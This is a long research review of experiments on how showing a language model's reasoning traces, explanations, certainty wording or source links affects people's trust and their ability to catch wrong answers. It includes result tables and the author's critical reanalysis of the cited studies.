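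The closest available figures come from a small test of a tool that explains possible security flaws in code, described in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026). Only 6 of the 16 participants opened the tool's optional in-depth explanation, 12 times in total. But 12 participants opened the short explanations of individual steps, 134 times in total, and 11 used links from a step to the relevant code. These participants were willing to open explanations, at least brief ones tied to the line they were working on. A long reasoning trace behind a single button is more like the in-depth explanation, though 16 programmers are weak evidence of what chatbot users do. In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), a participant who had skimmed an ordinary reasoning display reported spending more time with a version that users could edit.

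Most experiments on reasoning traces avoid this problem by putting the trace on the screen, as Palod and colleagues did, but participants may still not read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident that participants often did not read the explanations they were shown. They asked people to predict whether university students would drop out, then showed them an AI system's prediction and, in most versions, an explanation of which facts had counted towards it. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation missed the instruction. Across the study, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases.

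The result overstates how little people read. The hidden instruction came in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid it too well. The explanations also came from a simple prediction system rather than a language model. Participants spent about four times as long on predictions with written explanations as on those without, so they evidently read at least some of the text. They also spent 46% less time when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed. People seem to read explanations mainly when they have a reason to, such as when the AI disagrees with them, so they largely don't check for errors they share with it.

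In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) logged how 372 people used four layouts for a chatbot's citations. Participants had to watch a video about the layout and then cite at least four sources in a short essay. The logs can show which layout makes sources easier to use. They can't show how many people would have opened any by choice, because the task required everyone to use them.

Experiments of this kind can therefore mislead about products that hide the trace by default. Suppose that a visible trace makes people accept 10 percentage points more wrong answers in an experiment, and that one user in 20 opens the panel containing the trace in the product. If the trace affects only those who open the panel, and they react as the participants did, the average increase is 0.05 × 10, or half a percentage point. Both assumptions are doubtful. The people who open the panel may already suspect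 a mistake and read more critically. The closed panel may also affect users who never open it. In the coding tool Cursor, for example, the reasoning is collapsed behind a line such as "Thought for X seconds", according to a reply in the forum thread *How can you make thinking visible?*, and that line might reassure users who never click on it. To measure the effect in a real product, researchers would have to randomize whether users get a panel and record who opens it.

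## Does showing the model's reasoning raise trust?

People who see a model's reasoning tend to trust the model slightly more than people who see only its answer. The most direct evidence comes from Fernandes and colleagues, who showed reasoning to some participants and withheld it from others. Palod and colleagues also found that reasoning traces tended to raise people's confidence in a model's answers, including wrong ones.

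### Law-school admission problems with and without reasoning

Fernandes and colleagues recruited 570 people in the United States and analysed the results of 559 of them. Each person received ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. One problem quoted Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common and asked which of five statements most nearly paralleled it. A chatbot appeared beside each problem, and participants had to consult it at least once before answering. They used one of three versions:

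- In the answer-only version (187 people), the chatbot gave just its final answer.
- In the full-trace version (183 people), the chatbot showed its reasoning trace first, and participants pressed a button if they wanted to see the final answer.
- In the summary version (189 people), the chatbot gave a short summary of its reasoning together with the answer.

The researchers picked problems on which the underlying models did equally well, with five of the ten answers correct. They did not tell participants how accurate the chatbot was. At the end, participants filled in questionnaires about their trust in the AI and their experience of using it.

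| Average result | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Problems solved, of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation of own score | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |
| Enjoyment (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

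Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the AI significantly more than the answer-only group did (p = .030 for the full trace and .011 for the summary). Trust was almost the same with the full trace as with the shorter summary.

These differences are small. The version of the chatbot accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in trust ratings. The summary raised trust by 0.22 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the summary group would report more trust than a random person from the answer-only group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect.

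Seeing the model's reasoning did not significantly change participants' confidence in their own answers. They rated this confidence after each problem on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 80.7 with the answer only, 81.1 with the full trace and 83.3 with the summary. The researchers asked how confident people were in the AI's answer only when they had seen reasoning, so there is no baseline for that question.

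The extra trust did not come with better results. People with the summary solved about as many problems as people with the answer only, and people with the full trace solved about 0.7 fewer. All three groups thought they had solved about eight, so the full-trace group overestimated its score the most. The average Brier score in every group was worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always reporting 50% confidence.

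### Did trust make people overrate themselves?

Fernandes and colleagues suspected that people who thought well of the AI might take this as a sign that they were doing well themselves. They tested the idea with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome runs through some third variable. For each such variable:

Indirect effect = a × b

Here a is the effect of the trace on the third variable, and b is the association between that variable and overestimation with the other variables held constant. The researchers tested trust and hedonic quality as third variables at the same time. Hedonic quality, called enjoyment in the table above, is how interesting, exciting and novel people found the chatbot.

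For the full trace, a was 0.45 and b was 0.15 for enjoyment, which gives an indirect effect of about 0.07 standard deviations. For trust, a was 0.26 and b was 0.09, which gives about 0.02, and the researchers could not distinguish this b from zero. The results for the summary were very similar. They concluded that enjoyment, not trust, accounted for the link between seeing reasoning and overestimating one's score. They argue that people find fluent text easy and pleasant to follow, and mistake this ease for understanding the problem.

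The finding is weaker than it sounds. The full-trace group's overestimation exceeded the answer-only group's by 0.70 of a problem, and the indirect effect of 0.07 standard deviations accounts for only about 0.14 of that. Trust and enjoyment were closely correlated (0.65), which makes their effects hard to separate, and trust also had a significant indirect effect when the researchers analysed it alone. They measured enjoyment after the task and did not vary it independently, so people may have enjoyed the chatbot more because they thought they had done well.

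### Other differences between the three versions

The full trace came from gpt-oss-20b, while the other two versions used GPT-5. The two models were equally accurate on these problems but may have written in different styles. Because of the button, people with the full trace were also the only ones who could finish a problem without seeing the AI's final answer. The lower scores in that group could be due to the length of the trace, the model that wrote it or the hidden answer.

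The comparison between the summary group and the answer-only group is cleaner, since GPT-5 produced the outputs for both, but the summary wasn't the only difference between them. After every problem, people who had seen reasoning also rated how useful it was, whether it matched the answer and how much confidence they had in the AI's answer. Answering these questions ten times could have affected how they felt about the AI by the end.

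The answer-only chatbot was also unusually terse. Ordinary chatbots often include some reasons in their answers, so adding a reasoning trace to those might raise trust less than adding one to an answer without reasons.

Participants' comments suggest that many did not study the reasoning closely. In the full-trace group, 35% described using the AI mainly as a source of answers, compared with 27.5% in the summary group. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group said they worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's. About 10% of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and one participant asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". Average trust was still as high in the full-trace group as in the summary group.

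### Faulty rationales and expressions of doubt

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested which features of a rationale affect trust. Its 68 participants put six factual questions to a chatbot and decided whether to accept the answers. Some participants saw the rationale immediately, some after a short delay, and others only after pressing a button. Everyone saw both correct and incorrect rationales. Some rationales ended with a sentence expressing confidence, some with a sentence expressing doubt, and some with neither.

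In one example, the chatbot correctly answered that Miami is not on the American West Coast. The faulty rationale placed Miami in California but also on the Atlantic, and still ended with the right conclusion.

| Rationale | Trust in the information (1 to 5) | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Shown immediately | 3.92 | 89% |
| Shown after a delay | 3.91 | 95% |
| Shown on demand | 4.03 | 88% |
| Correct | 4.09 | 94% |
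| Incorrect | 3.81 | 86% |
| With a confident sentence | 4.14 | 96% |
| With neither sentence | 3.97 | 91% |
| With a doubtful sentence | 3.75 | 84% |

Correctness and certainty wording both significantly affected trust, but format did not. The gap between confident and doubtful wording (0.39 points) was, if anything, larger than the gap between correct and incorrect rationales (0.28 points), even though the added sentence gave no information about the question. Certainty wording also affected trust in the chatbot as a whole, which averaged 3.95 with a confident sentence, 3.76 with no added sentence and 3.55 with a doubtful one.

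The 86% acceptance rate for answers with faulty rationales is less alarming than it looks, because accepting the answer about Miami was the right decision. Many people know where Miami is and can judge the answer without a rationale. Some participants did notice when the reasoning didn't fit the answer, and said this made them warier.

The format result is weak evidence that format makes no difference. Only 22 or 23 people used each format, and their ratings varied enough that the margin of error on a difference between two formats is about 0.4 points, nearly twice the effect of the summary in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment. Sun and colleagues also don't report how many people in the on-demand group opened the rationale.

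The paper states that incorrect rationales reduced trust compared with no rationale, but its experiment can't establish this because every version included a rationale. For the same reason, it can't show whether people trust an answer more with a correct rationale than without one.

### Longer explanations of the same answer

Earlier work does include a version without reasons. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. The paper later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). It used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are far weaker than current models, but the study is mainly about how people react to the text.

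In the second experiment, 179 people each judged 40 answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions. Some answers came with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" (a median of nine words). Others came with a short explanation (a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or a long one (64 to 115 words). At each length, the wording expressed high, medium or low certainty.

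Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. The Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a difference than no difference, were over 100 for short explanations against none and 25 for long against short. These are strong evidence that both differences exist, but they don't measure how large the differences are.

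Longer explanations raised people's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, and did not help them tell the two apart. The researchers measured how well people distinguished them using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data moderately favoured no real difference.

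Certainty wording had a strong effect with all three models. Unlike length, it could be useful, because the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated a chatbot that uses this information by keeping only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's probability. Compared with the models' default explanations in the first experiment, people's AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.69 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and from 0.60 to 0.65 for PaLM 2. They chose the cut-offs between high, medium and low certainty using the same data, which probably inflated these results. But for GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.65.

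Wording can make trust more accurate if the model sounds sure when it is likely to be right. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the wording was unrelated to whether the rationale was correct, so it raised or lowered trust without making it more accurate.

### Made-up explanations and statements of good intentions

If people trust explanations for their reasoning, a false or empty explanation should earn less trust. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Why Would You Suggest That?* with 99 people who imagined they were reporters choosing a headline. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the suggestions. Some came with an explanation of how the model had chosen the headline, some with no explanation, and some with a completely fake one that the researchers had told the model to invent. One version opened with a claim to have thought deeply and considered many possibilities.

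Participants rated the suggestions one at a time. Their trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the versions (p = 0.60). They trusted suggestions about as much whether the explanation was genuine, fake or missing. This experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that explanations generally raise trust, at least for a task where people can judge the result themselves.

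The pattern changed when participants ranked several suggestions side by side. They ranked suggestions with genuine explanations above those with fake ones, and both above the one that only claimed deep thought. So people can sometimes see a difference, although chatbot users normally see one answer at a time.

The rankings are weaker evidence in favour of explanations than they appear. Participants ranked a suggestion with an explanation against the claim of deep thought, which some of them named as a reason for distrust, but never against a plain headline. Each set of instructions could also produce a different headline, so participants may have ranked the headlines as well as the explanations. The researchers counted an explanation as genuine if they had not asked the model to lie, which doesn't guarantee that it was faithful.

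Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) found in *Watching AI Think* that a "thinking" display can raise ratings without containing any reasoning about the user's problem. They had 234 people ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. Before the reply, some participants saw a five-second panel in which the chatbot wrote that it aimed to give expert guidance based on reliable knowledge. Others saw a statement about being empathetic and supportive, or no panel. The researchers generated the advice with the same prompt in every version.

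On a scale of "understanding and trust" from 0 to 100, the chatbot scored 71.6 with the expertise statement, 65.4 with the emotional one and 61.7 with no panel. Only the score with the expertise statement was significantly higher than the score with no panel. One participant took the display as confirmation that the chatbot drew on reliable sources, but the display stressed reliability because the researchers had instructed the model to do so. The score is an imperfect measure of trust because only one of its four items is about trust, while the other three are about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions.

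### How large is the effect, and what produces it?

The best estimate of the effect on trust is the 0.3 standard deviations that Fernandes and colleagues found for the summary. Cox and colleagues' expertise statement had a slightly larger effect, just under 0.4 standard deviations, though on a broader scale. Sharma and colleagues found no significant effect when people saw one suggestion at a time. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, trust differed by just under 0.4 standard deviations between a confident and a doubtful sentence. The tasks and scales differ too much for a precise comparison, but a single sentence about certainty seems to affect trust about as much as a summary of the reasoning.

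Much of the effect seems to come from the impression the text makes. People gave higher ratings to longer explanations that did not help them judge the answer, and to advice that came with a statement of expertise but was otherwise the same. The content matters too, since people trusted faulty rationales less, but readers can only mark down the faults they notice.

Some formats for showing reasoning may make people less inclined to look for faults. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, and with these formats they had high trust and low willingness to verify.

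The effect may also change as people get used to seeing reasoning. Fernandes and colleagues' measure of enjoyment includes novelty, and their participants used the chatbot for about an hour at most. Someone who sees a model's reasoning every day may stop being impressed by it or come to trust the model for other reasons, such as how often its answers turn out to be right.

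## Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

Seeing a model's reasoning slightly raises people's trust in its answers, and this may apply to wrong answers as well as correct ones. In most experiments with known errors, explanations led people to accept more correct answers. The evidence that explanations also help people reject wrong answers is weaker, and a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can leave people worse off than if they had no help.

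### Problems that readers could not check

Palod and colleagues studied how explanations affect people who can't check an answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each eight problems from the advanced entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. One problem was to find the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The participants had studied mathematics, physics and chemistry at school, so they could follow an explanation, but few could solve problems at this level.

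DeepSeek R1 had answered half of each person's problems correctly and half incorrectly. Each of the five groups, of about 25 people each, saw something different next to R1's answers.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination, in points | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 43.9% |
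| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 40.9% |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 41.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full trace told correct answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided arguments. The full trace raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. People who saw a summary or a one-sided argument also did better than people who saw only the answer. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped.

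False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation. This contradicts the paper's claim that traces and one-sided explanations increased it. Only one-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers, and only by 4 points.

All of these differences are uncertain, because each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements. For two rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

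1.96 × √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.14, or 14 points

The rate at which people accepted wrong answers differed by at most 7 points between the bare answer and each of the other four versions, well within this margin. Discrimination combines two rates, so differences in it have a larger margin, about 19 points. Even the largest improvement over the bare answer, 15 points, could be due to chance.

In a simple comparison of percentages, people made the right judgement 7.3 points more often with two-sided arguments than with the bare answer, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The researchers' regressions, which allow for differences between people and problems, are a little more favourable to the two-sided arguments. In these, the odds of a right judgement were 28% lower with the bare answer than with both sides (p = .032). The full trace did as well as the two-sided arguments (an odds ratio of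 1.01), but the researchers did not test it directly against the bare answer.

The best evidence for showing both sides comes from comparing it with one-sided arguments. People who saw only the case for a wrong answer had 1.73 times the odds of accepting it as people who saw both sides (p = .017), although the raw gap of 11 points is again inside the margin of error. Part of that gap may be general caution, since people who saw both sides also accepted fewer correct answers. For example, R1 got the integral right, and the case against its answer was a list of possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, that a model could produce for any answer.

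### Familiar problems and helpful explanations

Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table gives the percentage of R1's answers that they then judged correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
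| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Trace summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |

People who knew the solution did best with no explanation or a short summary, while those who might have solved the problem did best with two-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided arguments for people who can't solve a problem at all, but in that group the full trace did slightly better, with the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust.

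The percentages in the first column are based on very few judgements. The paper does not give the counts, but the percentages and totals are consistent with 11 to 35 judgements per row, so the 61.5% is probably 8 out of 13. They also imply that participants already knew the solution to 35 of the 192 problems shown with a bare answer, but only 11 of the 200 shown with a full trace. This imbalance makes the bare answer look better than it was. When the problems they already knew are excluded, participants correctly judged about 47% of the bare answers and about 58% of the answers with some kind of explanation. This comparison is after the fact, but it suggests that explanations helped more than the overall figures indicate.

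After each judgement, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how R1 reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the full traces. So people found R1's own traces less helpful for this than the one-sided arguments, which another model wrote.

People who called a trace helpful had accepted most answers, whether correct or wrong. The reported percentages imply that they had accepted about 89% of correct answers and 84% of wrong ones. Those who called it unhelpful had accepted about 53% and 22%, so they were much better at telling the two apart. A trace that makes sense may stop people looking for mistakes, or people may call a trace helpful because they have already decided that its answer is right.

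### When the explanation is convincing and wrong

In an earlier experiment, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared how well people judged claims when given right and wrong explanations (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*). They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia pages to fool readers. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw a paragraph, generated by GPT-3.5 from Wikipedia passages, with a verdict on whether the claim was true and the reasons for it. Another group saw two paragraphs, one for the claim and one against it.

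With the single explanation, people judged 74% of the claims correctly, compared with 59% for people who had no help. But they were much less accurate than those without help on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

| Shown with the claim | People's accuracy where GPT-3.5's explanation was right | People's accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
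| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Whether explanations help overall therefore depends on how often the model is right. Compared with no help, a single explanation raises people's accuracy by 26 points when it is right and lowers it by 14 when it is wrong. If p is the share of claims the model gets right, explanations help overall when 26p > 14(1 − p), or when p is above 0.35. Compared with the single explanation, two-sided arguments raise accuracy by 21 points where that explanation is wrong and lower it by 14 where it is right, so they produce more correct judgements only if p is below 0.60. GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of the claims, so the single explanation produced more correct judgements overall.

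These thresholds assume that a model's accuracy doesn't affect how people react to it. If that's true, two-sided arguments are a poor default for today's much more accurate models, unless missing an error does far more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

The experiment also doesn't show that the reasons helped. People who got no explanation didn't see GPT-3.5's verdict either, so the verdict alone could account for some or all of the gain from 59% to 74%. Anyone who copied every verdict would have scored 78%.

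Some people got the right answer despite a wrong explanation. In 40.7% of these cases, they had noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labelled as false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave a place of death and a cemetery that confirmed the claim. One participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

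Readers have no such clue when a wrong explanation is consistent. Another claim, which was false, was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. GPT-3.5 repeated this error in its supporting paragraph and correctly ranked him fifth in its opposing paragraph. A reader who knows little about baseball can only guess which to believe. When participants saw both sides, they most often based their decision on which paragraph was more convincing.

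*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes similar overreliance among people who checked AI-generated answers against reference documents. A model's explanation of whether the document supported an answer let people decide quickly, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate. Long answers could make the problem worse.

### Mistakes inside the reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which flaws people notice in models' reasoning about moral questions. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained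 an error, then rated how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

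People noticed most of the contradictions and inventions but missed about 60% of the omissions. To spot an omission, the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. Omissions were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in reasoning from six current models, occurring in roughly 56 to 68% of the samples. Some may be harmless, because a writer can reasonably skip a step that the reader will find obvious.

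Participants in Park and colleagues' study reported average trust below the midpoint of the scale even when the reasoning was intact, although the paper warns of blind trust. People withdrew trust when they noticed a mistake. Among those who saw flawed reasoning, trust averaged 1.99 for those who noticed the error and 3.12 for those who missed it, which was close to the score for intact reasoning.

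They may also have looked harder for mistakes when they disliked the verdict. Those who agreed more with the model tended to report fewer errors (a correlation of −0.29). This fits Spillner and colleagues' finding that people spend less time on an AI's advice when it agrees with them. But people could also have turned against a verdict after finding a flaw in the argument for it.

The researchers also varied the tone. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning used hedging words such as "might", 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Tone had almost no effect on agreement or trust. These percentages seem to cover both flawed and intact reasoning, since they average about 46% and people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed examples. Some of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement.

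All participants saw reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have judged the verdicts more or less accurately without it. Asking them about errors also prompted them to look for one, which chatbots rarely do.

Lim and colleagues also tested whether any of their six formats makes a mistake easier to find. They recruited their 50 participants through announcements in class and used arithmetic, logic and factual problems. For this task, each participant saw one problem worked through in every format, with a planted mistake in some of them.

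When a plain step-by-step solution contained a mistake, participants picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time. The rate was 90.5% for solutions divided into smaller questions, 57.1% for those that first set out a plan, and 52.2% for those built on a general template. However, participants also reported mistakes in 20.8% of the correct solutions divided into smaller questions, compared with 7.7% of the correct plain ones.

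The planned format was the most popular overall (26% of participants chose it, against 22% for the plain one), but the divided format got the most votes for making errors easy to locate. People's overall preferences therefore don't reliably show which format helps them find mistakes.

The difference in false alarms is weak evidence, because each person judged only one solution in each format. The two rates are consistent with 5 false alarms out of 24 and 2 out of 26. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the plain format's score probably overstates how well people could do with a chatbot. Participants saw the same problem six times, so they could find a mistake by comparing a faulty solution with a correct one. They were also looking for faulty steps, and the task did not test whether they would reject a wrong final answer.

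### The evidence in favour

The most favourable result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used LSAT problems to compare an AI's prediction alone with the same kind of prediction plus other information.

| Shown to participants | Agreed with correct predictions | Recovered from wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
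| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Prediction and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People did better with the model's explanation, by 27 points when the AI was right and 20 points when it was wrong. A general increase in trust can't explain this, since it would have led people to follow more of the wrong predictions. People also rated the model's explanations highest for trust, so in this case higher trust went with better judgement. Even so, they failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

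Fernandes and colleagues also used LSAT-style problems, but found that a summary of the model's reasoning raised trust without improving scores. The two results show that the type of problem alone doesn't determine whether explanations help.

A smaller study, *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found that explanations raised people's accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. Twenty volunteers used a network of ratings from the online community Advogato to work out how much one member would trust another. They answered 12 of these questions twice, once on their own and once with step-by-step reasoning from one of three language models.

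This is reasonable evidence that an explanation can teach people how to do an unfamiliar task. The volunteers knew nothing about the subject beforehand, and the models' reasoning explained it to them. The result doesn't show whether explanations help people catch wrong answers, because the researchers hid each model's final answer to make people read the reasoning. They also did not report separate results for right and wrong reasoning, although the same three models were right only about 67% of the time on Advogato questions in the main part of the study. Seeing each question twice may have helped too, if the version with an explanation tended to come second.

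### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compared explanations with different things. Si and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared them with no help from the AI, so people could improve just by learning the AI's answer, or by following its reasoning to the answer. In Palod and colleagues, Fernandes and colleagues and the favourable LSAT study, everyone saw the AI's answer, which is closer to the choice a chatbot's designers face. These three studies' estimates of the benefit range from none to large.

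The reader's ability to check an explanation also matters. An LSAT problem contains the information needed to solve it, so a reader can check each step against the text. Someone who reads that Joe Torre ranked third has nothing to check it against, and many of Palod and colleagues' participants didn't know enough mathematics to check a substitution in an integral. But being able to check is not enough, since most of Fernandes and colleagues' participants did not report comparing the AI's answer with one of their own.

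Explanations also differ in whether they reveal the mistake. The people who resisted GPT-3.5's wrong explanations had often noticed a contradiction, and contradictions were among the easiest flaws to spot in Park and colleagues' experiment. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests that explaining a model's uncertainty could reduce overreliance by drawing attention to inconsistencies in its output. If a stronger model contradicts itself less often, its remaining errors may be harder to catch from its explanations alone.

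## Does access to sources help more than an explanation?

Readers who can't find the mistake in an explanation can look at the material behind the answer. If they are given only a link, they have to search a whole page. With a quoted passage they don't have to search, but they see only what a person or program selected. With the full document or dataset, they can also look for what the answer left out, although this takes much longer.

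Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) directly compared links to sources with explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Links made people less likely to accept wrong answers, while explanations made them more likely to. The benefit of links was modest, and the links in the study led to real and mostly accurate pages, which commercial products don't always provide.

### Thinking aloud with ChatGPT

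Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT in June 2024. One question was whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado, and another was how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles with each square. Participants could ask ChatGPT follow-up questions and open its sources, but could not search the web themselves.

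ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those 13. They then tried the questions again with suggested prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". Participants changed their answers in only three of the 47 repeats. All three changes were from wrong to right, but in two of them ChatGPT had simply given the right answer the second time. Participants' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, mostly without a change in their answers.

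Sources seemed more useful than repeated questioning. Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these cases they had checked sources. One person believed ChatGPT's answer to the rice question, which assumed the wrong size of board, until they read the sources. But participants still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer in four of the 30 cases where they had looked at sources.

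Those 30 cases were 64% of the cases in which ChatGPT provided sources. This rate is far higher than click rates in ordinary use, probably because participants were trying to get the answer right in front of a researcher.

### Links and explanations in one experiment

Kim and colleagues preregistered their main experiment (recorded their plan before collecting data) and recruited 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly. In each set of four, one of Theta's answers came alone, one with an explanation, one with three clickable sources, and one with both. Participants did not know how accurate Theta was.

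The explanations came from GPT-4o and the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, both in the summer of 2024. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Discrimination, in points | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) |
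|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5 | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3 | 5.61 |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers sounded more plausible than its right ones. The changes between rows are more informative. Compared with a bare answer, sources raised agreement with correct answers by 6 points and cut agreement with wrong ones by 10. An explanation raised agreement with correct answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by 5.

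Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the main choice for designers is whether to add links. In this experiment, people given both an explanation and links were slightly more likely to accept a correct answer than people given only an explanation, and 6 points less likely to accept a wrong one. If this pattern holds elsewhere, adding good links helps no matter how accurate the model is.

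Removing the explanation and leaving only the links is a harder choice, because people then accepted fewer wrong answers (by 8.7 percentage points) but also fewer correct ones (by 6.5 points). People judge more answers correctly with both the explanation and the links if the model gets more than about 57% of questions right (6.5p > 8.7(1 − p), where p is the share it gets right). Most current models are well above that on ordinary factual questions, though accepting a wrong answer can do more harm than rejecting a correct one.

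Sources also made people more confident. When Theta was wrong, people's confidence in their final answer averaged 5.43 with sources and 4.92 with Theta's answer alone, even though they agreed with Theta less often with sources. Some of that confidence probably came from people who had found the right answer in a source. An explanation raised confidence about as much.

In their comments, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta when its answer conflicted with its sources. Another 29 said they had done so when it gave no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag".

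Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at just under half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, 83.3% of those with consistent explanations, and about 73% of those with no explanation. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways, but the result fits the findings of Si and colleagues and of Park and colleagues.

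### Who opened the links?

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. Another 45 opened at least one every time Theta provided links, and they account for 180 of the 318 answers for which anyone opened a link.

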